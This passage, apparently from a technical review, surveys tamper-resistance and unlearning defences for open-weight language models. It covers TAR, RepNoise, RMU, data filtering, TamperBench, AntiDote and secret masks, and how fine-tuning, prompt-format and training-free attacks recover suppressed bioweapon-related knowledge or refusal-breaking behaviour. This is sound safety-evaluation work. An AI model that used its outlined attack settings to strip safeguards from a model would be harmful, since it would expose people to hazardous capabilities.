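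AdamW may also prolong the damage. At its usual settings, its average of squared gradients retains a trace of a very large value for about 1,000 steps, which shrinks later updates. A run that begins with a spike could therefore recover slowly even after the gradients return to normal. Qi and colleagues did not test this, but it would fit the long plateaus in TAR's loss.

### Comparison with the exploding gradients of 2018

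The exploding gradients that Athalye and colleagues described came from very long computations, so attackers had to compute gradients another way. TAR adds no such computation, and ordinary software computes the model's gradients correctly. The attack with the longer warmup used the same kind of gradient as the failed attacks but took shorter steps at first.

TAR therefore fits the broader idea of gradient masking, though it does not have obfuscated gradients in the strict 2018 sense. The gradient is correct at the released weights, but the slope changes so quickly that an optimizer with common settings steps beyond the region where the gradient is accurate.

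Slowed convergence is a less convincing explanation, since the successful attack used no more steps or compute than the failed ones. Some slowdown may remain, because the warmup alone takes 100 steps, while the attack on LLMU brought the loss down in under 20. Such a delay would not deter an attacker with access to suitable hardware. (Qi and colleagues used four H100 GPUs.)

Gradient masking near the released weights also does not show whether the knowledge survived TAR or the attack taught it again. Qi and colleagues tested this separately by fine-tuning both defended models on data that should not teach the missing abilities, and the models largely regained them.

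### How averaging hid the successful attacks

The first version of the TAR paper summarised its biology results as an average of 31.3% over 28 attacks. Qi and colleagues object that this average depends on which attacks the developers chose to include. Most of the 28 differed only in their settings, and the two that used LoRA largely defeated the defence.

Two attacks have little influence on an average of 28. If all 28 left the model at 25%, and the two LoRA attacks then began restoring it to 70%, the average would rise by only 3.2 points, although an attacker could now recover nearly all of the lost capability. Adding near-copies of the failed attacks would lower the average and make the defense look stronger without changing the model.

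Only two of the 28 attacks used LoRA, which is among the most common ways to fine-tune a large model. That share is probably too low for the average to reflect even what attackers typically do. Qi and colleagues argue that a security claim should put the worst case first, which for TAR meant the two LoRA attacks. They also advise evaluators to repeat each attack with different random seeds and report the run in which the defence did worst.

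### Knowledge that a different prompt could reach

Tamirisa and colleagues released two versions of the biology model. The first scored near chance on WMDP-Bio in the standard test, which presents each question as plain text and compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D. Qi and colleagues put the same questions into Llama 3's chat format. The model then tended to write out an answer instead of starting with a letter, so they had GPT-4o and human readers identify the option it had chosen. Accuracy was above 45% whether GPT-4o or the human readers judged the answers.

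An even smaller change, adding Llama's special marker for the beginning of a text to the plain format, raised the defended model's score from 24.0% to 39.8%. The undefended model's score rose only from 71.1% to 73.2%. No one had fine-tuned the defended model at this point, so it must already have held part of the supposedly missing knowledge.

This weakness is separate from gradient masking, and the second version did not have it. Across four combinations of chat format and opening marker, the second version scored between 24.3% and 28.1%. At the request of TAR's developers, Qi and colleagues used the second version for all the fine-tuning attacks described above, so the success of those attacks does not depend on the first version's weakness.

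### Side effects of TAR

The second model resisted changes of prompt better, but it also had trouble with harmless biology questions. When Qi and colleagues asked it 100 basic ones, such as "What is microbiology?", it often replied with strings of unrelated words and fragments of computer code. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is how poorly GPT-2, an older language model, predicted the answers. Higher perplexity usually means less fluent text. The undefended model scored 3.8, the first TAR model 5.0 and the second 16.4. Adding the opening marker raised the second model's perplexity to 91.6.

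The damage was not limited to biology:

| Test | Undefended model | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 20.4% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| BBH (reasoning) | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| TruthfulQA (truthful, informative answers) | 44.2% | 27.6% | 31.6% |
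| SORRY-Bench (compliance with harmful requests) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| HEx-PHI (compliance with harmful requests) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

These are the more favourable results from testing each model with and without the opening marker. When Qi and colleagues included the marker, the second model's scores on GSM8K, BBH and HumanEval fell to between 0% and 0.2%, while the undefended model's scores changed by less than four points.

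MMLU scores showed little of this damage. An evaluator can score MMLU by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to four letters, so a model can do fairly well without being able to write a coherent sentence. The other tests in the table require the model to write something. Tamirisa and colleagues had used MMLU to measure how much the biology defence reduced general ability, and a drop of around 11 points looked moderate. The drop in school mathematics was far larger, from 74.4% of problems solved to 4.8%. It is doubtful that such a model is useful, which is the first condition for genuine resistance.

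The model also scored worse on the two safety tests. The defence was meant to remove knowledge of biological weapons, but it made the model more willing to answer other harmful requests. Qi and colleagues suggest that the extra training may have overwritten some of the original refusal training, as ordinary fine-tuning often does.

### The corrections to TAR

In the final version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged two errors. The first was in the retain set, the data on which the model should keep performing well. One of its sources, a collection of instructions and answers, contained a significant amount of material from the forget set, so training had taught the model to preserve some of what it was supposed to remove. They cleaned the data and trained new models with the same method and settings, which removed the weakness to different prompts.

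The second error concerned the order of the data. They had meant to shuffle the passages differently for each run, but the Hugging Face software replaced their chosen seeds with a default one. The test attacks therefore presented the data only in orders already used to train the defence, which made the original test much easier than it appeared. Where a test attack also used the same optimizer, learning rate and batch size as a simulated one, its first 64 steps could closely repeat an attack the outer loop had trained the model to defeat. If the first few steps decide whether the model breaks, repeating them would affect the outcome of the whole run.

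Tamirisa and colleagues then repeated a 1,000-step attack five times, with the training data in a properly different order each time. The loss stayed high for about the first 500 steps in all five runs, but varied much more afterwards. They shortened the test attacks to 500 steps, ran each with three seeds, and reduced their claimed resistance from thousands of steps to hundreds.

The new results are more credible, and 500 steps is still nearly eight times the length of the simulated attacks. But Tamirisa and colleagues chose this limit after seeing where the defence became unreliable. It therefore reflects how the model behaved under one attack rather than an independent estimate of how long attackers can train, and nothing prevents an attacker from training for another 500 steps.

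Averaging over three seeds is also a weak test of the worst case. If an attack succeeds in one run out of five, all three runs will fail 51% of the time. When one of the three does succeed, the average is much lower than that run's score. For example, scores of 25%, 25% and 65% average to 38%.

The revised list of attacks still contained no warmup longer than 30 steps, so it omitted the schedule that had worked most consistently for Qi and colleagues. They had run that attack for 1,000 steps, so their result does not directly contradict the claim about 500 steps. But that narrower claim remains untested against the clearest known weakness.

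### Attacks that leave a broken model

In the attacks where TAR kept WMDP-Bio accuracy low, the models also lost much of their general knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because they hold the attacker responsible for preserving the model's other abilities. That is reasonable for these attacks, but, as with RepNoise, a model that breaks under one attack is weak evidence of resistance to others.

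Such a model gets about 25% on any four-option test, so a low WMDP-Bio score doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone. An attacker can also easily notice the failure, because the loss jumps within the first few steps. They can then stop, change the settings and restart from the intact weights, and each failed attempt may use only a small fraction of the compute of a full run.

Comparison with other defences supports the idea that TAR itself causes the collapse by making the model unstable under further training. In preliminary experiments, Tamirisa and colleagues found that many models with other safeguards kept their general abilities after the same attacks, so the learning rate was not too high for Llama 3 in general.

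That instability could also harm legitimate users. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that people who fine-tune a TAR model for harmless purposes must keep forget-set material out of their data, or the model may perform poorly. The biology model's forget set includes ordinary passages about cell biology, so a university group could accidentally break the model by fine-tuning it on its own research papers. A determined attacker could try a longer warmup to avoid the instability.

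## 2024 and 2025: whether the knowledge was removed or hidden

The attacks that broke TAR and RepNoise mostly trained the models on the material the defences were supposed to have removed, so the models could have relearned it rather than kept it. In late 2024, researchers tried to tell these possibilities apart by leaving that material out of the fine-tuning data.

### What the test can and cannot show

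Qi and colleagues proposed testing whether knowledge was removed or hidden by training the model on data that doesn't contain it. If the knowledge returns, it must still have been in the weights.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal precisely. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. An unlearning method has removed this fact if the final weights would have been the same, apart from random variation in training, had the true year been 1949. In symbols,

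I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ the weights after the original training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition only makes sense for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, and fine-tuning can only provide evidence that knowledge was hidden, not that it was removed. If accuracy does not return, the attack may have been too weak, for example because of a bad learning rate. Deeb and Roger add that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that uncovering some facts would leave the rest hidden.

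Older evaluations counted how many steps a model needed to relearn the material. Deeb and Roger object that nobody knows how many steps would indicate removal. The count is even less useful for defences designed to slow fine-tuning, because a successful one makes recovery slow whether or not the knowledge is still there.

### TAR and RepNoise on harmless data

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the second TAR biology model only on its retain set, using the 100-step warmup and cosine decay that had worked on the forget set. After 1,000 steps, the model had largely recovered its WMDP-Bio accuracy with both the developers' code and the Hugging Face program.

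Tamirisa and colleagues' own retain-set attacks had failed, but they lasted only 500 steps and used no warmup. A reader of those results alone could have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

Qi and colleagues did not repeat the retain-set training on a model that had never learned the biology, so some of the gain, though probably not most of it, could have come from new learning.

After fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples, a model treated with RepNoise largely regained its ability to answer harmful requests. The result comes from five runs with each of two training sets, scored on three tests of harmfulness. One set had ordinary questions answered in a changed persona and tone, and the other had ordinary instructions and answers from a public dataset. Harmless answers can make a model more willing to comply, but they cannot supply the content of a harmful answer, so that content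 must have survived RepNoise, which its developers had described as removing harmful information.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Unrelated data may be too different from the hidden knowledge to uncover it. Deeb and Roger therefore used data of the same kind as the forgotten facts, but without the facts they tested. They made a model unlearn a set of independent facts, retrained it on one part (T) and tested it on the rest (V). The model cannot learn V from T, because knowing the facts in one part doesn't help it guess those in the other. But if unlearning hides both parts in the same way, retraining on T should also help uncover V.

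They built four sets of questions:

- the years of major events in the 20th century
- MMLU questions, grouped so that the groups share little information
- WMDP questions, without those that rely on the same facts or test skills
- birth years of invented people, which the researchers first had to teach the model

Each run used 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. The main model was Llama 3 8B, and Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods. RMU pushes the model's activations on forget-set text towards a random vector. Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. They unlearned the facts as plain text but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, and measured the result as

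recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

For the three sets of facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had reduced accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. Most of the knowledge was therefore still there, although the rate slightly overstates how much because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 70%, for example, a rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, which is 81% of the original's advantage over chance.

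Deeb and Roger also strengthened RMU on the historical events until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, but retraining still recovered most of the forgotten years. A model can therefore seem broken and still hold the knowledge. This is another reason to treat the broken models that some attacks on TAR produced as weak evidence that the knowledge was removed.

Two controls make these results more convincing. The first used a model that had not been trained on the invented birthdays. Retraining it on T raised its accuracy on V to 31.2% at most, so it learned very little about V from T.

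For the second control, Deeb and Roger hid knowledge on purpose. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they froze those layers and trained the second half to suppress some birthdays and keep others. Accuracy fell to 35% on the suppressed birthdays and stayed at 82% on the others. The first half still held the knowledge, since its weights were frozen, and retraining quickly restored accuracy on the suppressed birthdays to 83%. The test can therefore detect hidden knowledge, at least when it is hidden in this rather artificial way.

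The one exception to the high recovery rates was when the model had learned the invented birthdays through ordinary fine-tuning. In that case, gradient difference and training on wrong answers brought the recovery rate below 35%. Guessing alone gives at least 25%, so little or nothing was recovered. RMU's recovery rate stayed high. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, which makes them easier to erase. If so, a developer who tests unlearning on facts added by fine-tuning will overestimate how well it works on facts from pretraining.

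They also tested RepNoise, splitting its own dataset into parts with little overlap and trying a wide range of learning rates and training lengths. After retraining, the protected model was about as accurate as the original. They left out TAR because it was already known to be weak against methods such as LoRA.

The method needs independent facts, so it cannot easily test whether a model has lost a skill such as programming, where practice on some problems helps with others.

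### Unlearning compared with refusal training

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, asked whether unlearning differs in practice from teaching a model to refuse. They compared three versions of Zephyr-7B: one trained with DPO to refuse hazardous questions, one unlearned with RMU, and one unlearned with negative preference optimization (NPO), which makes the unwanted answers less probable. The unprotected model scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio.

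| WMDP-Bio accuracy | Refusal training | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 27.9% | 29.9% | 29.5% |
| After fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 57.0% | 61.6% | 52.7% |
| After fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 57.3% | 62.4% | 47.4% |
| After changing activations but not weights | 50.7% | 64.7% | 45.1% |

Ten examples from outside the forget set cannot teach a model the answers to more than a thousand specialised questions. The last row is even stronger evidence that the knowledge was hidden rather than removed, because the RMU model did as well as the unprotected one without any further training. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models recovered completely.

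Knowledge was easier to recover after RMU than after refusal training, even though refusal training doesn't aim to remove it. Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning, like refusal training, mostly obscures knowledge. They see signs of deeper removal in NPO, which held up best against the smaller attacks. NPO also damaged the model more, lowering its MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it to 57.1%. Since 1,000 retain-set examples were enough to undo NPO completely, it seems to have made the knowledge harder to reach rather than removed it.

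### Deep Ignorance: leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues instead kept the knowledge out of the model from the start by filtering its training data. The first stage of the filter flagged any document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers in the WMDP-Bio forget set. A small classifier then judged whether each flagged document really contained hazardous material. Fewer than 10% of documents needed this more compute-intensive check, and filtering used less than 1% of the compute used for training.

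They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific and instructional material. The strong filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the term list caught, 8.4% of the first dataset and 9.4% of the second. The weak filter did the same on the first dataset but used the classifier on the second, where it removed 5.0%. They trained the filtered and unfiltered models on the same number of tokens.

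Filtering did not bring WMDP-Bio scores down to chance. The unfiltered model scored 52.8%, the strongly filtered one 39.9% and the weakly filtered one 41.2%. But some questions are easy to guess. Three other language models all answered 405 of them correctly from the options alone, and always picking the longest option scores 46%. On the remaining 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the filtered ones 34.7% and 33.9%. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones scored about at chance.

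In the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model for two passes through the WMDP-Bio forget set, which came to 305 million tokens and took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs. They ran the attack four times, twice on all the weights and twice with LoRA.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with two defences applied after ordinary training. The first, circuit breaking, trains a model so that its activations on harmful text are unrelated to the original ones. The second combines circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations during training so that the safeguard learns to work despite such changes. Filtering resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as these defences. They left out TAR because it was expensive and delicate to train, so the experiments do not compare filtering with meta-learned resistance.

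The attacks were long but varied little. All four runs used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the published curves show their average rather than the attacker's best run. O'Brien and colleagues expect other attacks to do better. Rosati and colleagues later tested the filtered models at other learning rates.

### Why this resistance counts as absent knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues filtered hazardous documents out of their models' training data, which is the first reason to attribute the models' resistance to missing rather than hidden knowledge. However, some hazardous documents probably got past the filter.

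The second reason comes from fine-tuning on unrelated data. O'Brien and colleagues repeated the attack with Wikipedia articles in place of biology papers. The filtered models' scores did not change, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Because this training uncovered hidden knowledge in the circuit-broken model, which had the same size and design, it should have had a good chance of uncovering any in the filtered models. Without that comparison, the filtered models' unchanged scores could mean that the attack was too weak.

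They also checked whether filtering had lowered scores only by leaving the models unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions. They trained the models on nearly 99,000 documents of such questions on other subjects. On the harder WMDP-Bio questions, the weakly filtered model then rose from 33.9% to 35.8%, and the unfiltered one from 43.6% to 45.6%. Both gained about two points, so unfamiliarity with the format cannot explain the gap between them.

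O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers to measure how well the models could use hazardous information supplied in a prompt. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, but those with circuit breaking did not. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model also gave some protection against such prompts, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning together with a prompt that contained the answer.

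Filtering training data is also limited to knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested a smaller model that other researchers had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. It was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than an unfiltered model. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for a general tendency such as complying with harmful requests.

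### How the cost of an attack should grow

As an attacker fine-tunes the model on more material, the loss on relevant text should fall gradually if the knowledge is absent. If it is hidden, the loss should drop steeply within the first few steps and then slow towards the pace of ordinary learning.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared the two cases using medicine as a harmless substitute for hazardous knowledge. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and gave the attacker the best learning rate they found for each model. When the models were fine-tuned on medical papers, the loss of a model treated with RMU fell steeply almost at once, while that of the filtered models fell more gradually.

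The RMU model started with a much higher loss than the filtered models, but the attacker needed less data to bring its loss down to that of an untreated model. At the largest size, a model trained without the medical documents took 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, and one trained with individual medical words and phrases blanked out took 13 times as many. A poor score at release therefore doesn't reliably predict how much work an attacker will have to do.

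A gradual curve doesn't prove that knowledge is absent, because slowed convergence would produce one too. Deeb and Roger's design could help distinguish the two. An attacker who kept training on T should eventually recover V as well if convergence was only slowed, but if the knowledge is absent, V should stay near chance however long the training lasts, because the attacker has to supply every fact.

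The main obstacle to attacking a filtered model is obtaining the data rather than running extra training steps. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

However, replacing absent knowledge can also take little training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters after removing the most medical 20% of the training text. At the largest size, the filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. That is far fewer than the 305 million tokens used against *Deep Ignorance*, but the two figures measure different things. Loss on medical papers can fall because a model picks up their style and vocabulary, without learning the facts that an exam would test. The unfiltered model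 was also small and may not have known much medicine, which would make it easy to match.

Glarou and Jaggi then added suppression to filtering. Every 50 steps of pretraining, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. The attacker needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. When they instead applied RMU to the filtered model after training, the attacker needed 150,000 tokens.

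They also found that an attacker can eliminate a high initial loss with little effort. In one small model, pretraining and suppression shared the optimizer's running averages of past gradients, and in another they kept separate ones. The first model's loss on medical papers was 10.99 above that of an unfiltered model, and the second's was only 0.47 above. Yet the attacker needed about 1.6 times as many tokens against the first model as against filtering alone, and 1.7 times as many against the second. Nearly all of the extra loss from sharing the averages vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning, as expected if the model had hidden the knowledge rather than lost it.

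With separate averages, the loss fell more gradually and stayed above the filtered model's throughout the attack. Missing documents cannot explain the difference, because neither model trained normally on the text the filter removed. Suppression may have erased medical knowledge the model picked up from the remaining text, or arranged the weights so that medicine is slower to learn. Glarou and Jaggi leave this question open.

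## 2025 and 2026: wider tests and newer defences

Until the end of 2024, most evidence about tamper resistance came from developers' attacks on their own defences or from re-tests of one or two defences. In 2025, researchers began to run the same attacks against dozens of models, and in 2026 they began to search for the best attack settings for each model. Some newer defences no longer simulate fine-tuning. Some models hardened against fine-tuning were broken by attacks that involve no training.

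### Eleven attacks on 65 unlearned models

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and kept eight versions of the model from each training run. They also included the biology model that TAR's developers had released, for a total of 65 models.

Each model faced eleven attacks. Five used only prompts, two disturbed the model's activations, and one deleted some of its weights. The other three fine-tuned the model, one on Wikipedia text and two on biology papers. Of the two that used biology papers, one trained with LoRA and the other updated all the weights. The fine-tuning runs were very short, with at most 16 steps and 128 examples.

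The table covers five of the eight methods, using the version of each that best balances unlearning and usefulness. Writing quality is the score on MT-Bench, a test of long written answers.

| | WMDP-Bio before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Writing quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
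| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

A single update raised WMDP-Bio accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR was the only method that held up against fine-tuning, but its model could barely write. Che and colleagues combined both facts in an unlearning score:

score = (fall in WMDP-Bio accuracy − fall in usefulness) ÷ (original accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

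TAR lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy by 42 points and their measure of usefulness by 38, so it scored only 0.09. Circuit breaking scored 0.96.

Gradient masking could also explain TAR's resistance in this test. Qi and colleagues had broken TAR's biology model with a learning rate that rose over 100 steps, a schedule too long for this test's 16-step attack. An attack this short can expose a weak safeguard, but it may end before the optimizer gets past an obstacle near the released weights.

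Che and colleagues also asked whether the result of one attack predicts the result of another. Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how much the eleven attacks recovered. The largest pattern separated the two fine-tuning attacks on biology papers from the other nine. Even those two attacks often gave different results on the same model, so surviving one kind of fine-tuning is weak evidence that a model will survive another.

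Fine-tuning was more useful for estimating how well a model would resist prompt attacks. The better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 models. The evidence is narrower than the number of models suggests, because all 65 descend from one original model and most are successive versions from the same few training runs.

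### TamperBench: a separate search for each model

In February 2026, Hossain and colleagues published a benchmark that lets the attacker adjust the attack to the model. They tested 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The safeguard under test was refusal. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which measures whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

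Eight of the nine attacks used fine-tuning. Two of these used only harmless text, to represent users who damage a safeguard by accident. Two used openly harmful examples, and another used harmful examples translated into French. The remaining three, called jailbreak-tuning, trained the model to comply whenever a request came with a particular kind of phrase. The ninth attack changed the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing its weights.

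Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials of each fine-tuning attack on each model. An automated search chose the learning rate (from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³), number of steps, batch size, schedule and prompt format. They then discarded trials in which the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by more than a tenth, and kept the most harmful of the rest.

Without this limit, the MMLU-Pro score of one defended model, ReFAT, fell from 40% to zero in its most harmful version.

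The limit is hard to apply precisely, though. Hossain and colleagues used 140 questions, so a score of 44% has a standard error of about 4 points, roughly the drop that the limit allows. The search must therefore sometimes have kept a damaged model or discarded a sound one.

Jailbreak-tuning was usually the most damaging attack, even though only 2% of its training examples were harmful. Harmful fine-tuning with LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on 14 of the 21 models while using less compute.

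Hossain and colleagues ranked Triplet, an extension of circuit breaking, as the leading defence. It lowered the average score across malicious attacks from 0.77 to 0.52 and left general ability almost unchanged. But it lowered the worst-case score only from 0.88 to 0.87, so an attacker who tries several methods and keeps the best would do almost as well as against the undefended model.

TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.21, more than Triplet did, but the TAR model scored only 16% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 44% for the undefended model. Guessing gives about 10%, since most questions have ten options. The usefulness rule compares each attacked model with the same model before the attack, so an attacked TAR model can pass while scoring little better than guessing.

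Triplet's advantage over the undefended model shrank from 0.25 to 0.06 in a later version of the study. The attacks now used 1,350 examples and could run for up to 1,024 steps, and jailbreak-tuning used only harmful examples. On a different automatic scorer, Triplet averaged 0.70, TAR 0.41 and the undefended model 0.76. The change of scorer may explain part of the drop, but a lead that shrinks this much is a poor basis for choosing a defence.

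### What a separate search can detect

Suppose an evaluator picks attack settings s₀ that work well on an undefended model U, then uses them on a defended model D. With H for the harmfulness after an attack, the apparent resistance is

H(U, s₀) − H(D, s₀)

A defence can raise this number merely by changing which settings work. If it makes the loss steeper around the released weights, for example, the best learning rate becomes smaller and the evaluator's old one fails. Searching separately for each model measures something else:

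max over s of H(U, s) − max over s of H(D, s)

Changing which settings work best does not affect this difference, provided the search covers the new ones. TAR's biology model shows how far the two measures can diverge. Under full fine-tuning with AdamW at a learning rate TAR had trained against, TAR stayed near 25% on WMDP-Bio, while a model treated with LLMU reached at least 55%. Under the best attack on each model, TAR reached 68% and the LLMU model at most 72%.

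Any resistance that remains after a thorough search could exist because the model lacks the knowledge or because it converges slowly. Distinguishing the two requires long runs, and Hossain and colleagues raised their step limit to accommodate models that learn slowly.

Forty trials are enough to find a common weakness but not a rare one. If 5% of the possible settings work, 40 random trials have an 87% chance of including at least one. If only 1% work, the chance is 33%. The automated search should do better than random choice because it uses the results of earlier trials, but this helps less against masking. When almost every failed run gets the same low score, the search can't use those scores to choose which settings to try next.

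A search also has to vary the settings that a defence's resistance might depend on. About a fifth of the learning rates that the benchmark samples at random lie between 10⁻⁶ and 4 × 10⁻⁶, so a weakness like the one TAR's biology model had at 2 × 10⁻⁶ would be easy to find. But the main search used only AdamW, without warmup, so it left out the schedule that had worked best against TAR.

Hossain and colleagues tried two other optimizers, SGD and AdaFactor, and found that the best attacks still used AdamW. However, they ran this check on an undefended model, so it does not show which optimizer works best against a defence. This matters because SOPHON's protection had depended heavily on the optimizer.

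### AntiDote: a second network as the attacker

*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, AAAI 2026) replaced TAR's compute-intensive simulated fine-tuning with a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs weights for another network. The hypernetwork takes the language model's activations on a harmful prompt as input and produces LoRA matrices intended to make the model comply.

Training alternates between two phases:

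1. Freeze the language model and train the hypernetwork, so that the model with the added matrices prefers harmful answers.
2. Freeze the hypernetwork and train the language model, so that it prefers refusals even with the matrices added.

In the second phase, a separate loss keeps the model useful. AntiDote computes it without the hostile matrices, so that the attack does not distort the training on ordinary tasks. The safety part of the procedure approximates

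min over d of max over φ of L_harm(θ + d + H_φ(X))

where θ stands for the original weights, d for the change the defender trains, X for the activations and H_φ for the hypernetwork with weights φ.

AntiDote tries to make harmful weights harder to reach with a small change to the model. This would be genuine resistance if the hypernetwork always found the most harmful small change. AntiDote does not deliberately obstruct an optimizer that later fine-tunes the model, whether by making gradients point the wrong way or by raising curvature.

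That condition is demanding because the hypernetwork produces its change in one pass, while a real attacker can make hundreds of updates, each computed from the result of the last. The language model might also learn activations that mislead the hypernetwork, which would be masking against an attacker that exists only in training. Retraining the hypernetwork throughout makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Thermometer encoding had failed for a similar reason, after its developers trained it against an attack that was too weak.

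Sanyal and colleagues tested their defence against 52 attacks on ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. They report up to 27.4% more robustness than earlier defences and a loss of less than 0.5% on general tests. The attacks include prompts and changes to activations as well as changes to weights, so only some of the 52 test resistance to fine-tuning.

AntiDote's main comparison uses the same 52 attacks against every defence, so it is not an adaptive test. A search like the one in TamperBench would be a reasonable start towards adaptive testing, but Hossain and colleagues did not test AntiDote.

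### A foundation model with a secret mask

AntiDote and TAR both need examples of what the attacker wants to teach the model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, wanted to make every kind of unauthorised fine-tuning less effective, including kinds the developer had not thought of. Their method changes the original training of the model:

1. Train briefly and find the 70% of weights with the largest gradients.
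2. Record which weights these are in a list called a mask.
3. Continue training only those weights and leave the other 30% at their random starting values.
4. Release all the weights but keep the mask secret.

Someone with the mask can fine-tune the trained weights and leave the frozen ones unchanged. Anyone else has to change both groups together, which should disrupt the model because it has adapted to the frozen weights' existing values.

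The theoretical argument uses the effect of one small step on the loss L from the original training:

ΔL ≈ −η⟨∇L, g⟩ + ½η² gᵀHg

Here g is the gradient for the new task, η the learning rate, and H the matrix of second derivatives. Wang and colleagues assume that curvature is high along the frozen weights, so the second term is positive. They conclude that a small enough step raises the loss by at least a constant times η².

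This does not follow, because high curvature limits the usable learning rate but does not prevent learning. When η is small, the first term outweighs the second unless the first is zero, and Wang and colleagues note that the first term can have either sign. If the new task's gradient points the same way as the original one, a small enough step lowers the loss. The argument also concerns the loss on the original training text, and an attacker may not mind if that rises as long as the model learns the new task.

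In the experiments, the masked model learned less than an ordinary one but still learned a good deal. The table shows results for full fine-tuning of a 1.1-billion-parameter model on four language tasks.

| Task | Ordinary model, before and after | Masked model, before and after | Masked model's gain as a share of the ordinary gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment (SST-2) | 50.7%, 83.1% | 50.8%, 76.0% | 78% |
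| Spotting duplicate questions (QQP) | 36.8%, 86.5% | 38.7%, 78.2% | 80% |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 36.8%, 71.2% | 32.8%, 59.5% | 78% |
| Judging whether a text answers a question (QNLI) | 50.6%, 79.4% | 50.7%, 63.8% | 45% |

On two other tasks, fine-tuning lowered the masked model's score. Wang and colleagues tried three common learning rates and longer training, and neither closed the gap. This is some evidence that the defence doesn't depend on one badly chosen fine-tuning setting, but a proper search would cover far more than three learning rates.

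The masked model may also have learned less during its original training. Both models were trained on only about 164 million tokens, and before fine-tuning both scored close to chance on several tasks, which is too low to show whether the mask preserved the model's abilities. A random mask of the same size suppressed fine-tuning less, so the number of frozen weights cannot be the whole explanation, but the choice of weights could still have affected what the model learned.

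The protection depends on keeping the mask secret, so an adaptive attack would try to infer it. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker could not do this from the sizes of the gradients, because the sizes for trained and frozen weights overlap. But they assume that the attacker knows neither the proportion of masked weights nor how masking affects gradients, although the paper describes both. They did not run an attack that tried to recover the mask. Even a partly correct mask could give an attacker some of the advantage that authorised users have.

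### Attacks that need no training

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, asked whether an attacker needs to fine-tune a hardened model at all. They tested two known methods that involve no training. One removes an internal signal associated with refusing, and the other controls how the model's reply begins. They applied these to refusal models hardened with TAR or with SEAM, a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities.

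According to their summary, the attacks raised the rate of harmful answers from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and test. The next table gives the rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three sets of harmful requests, before and after the most successful training-free attack.

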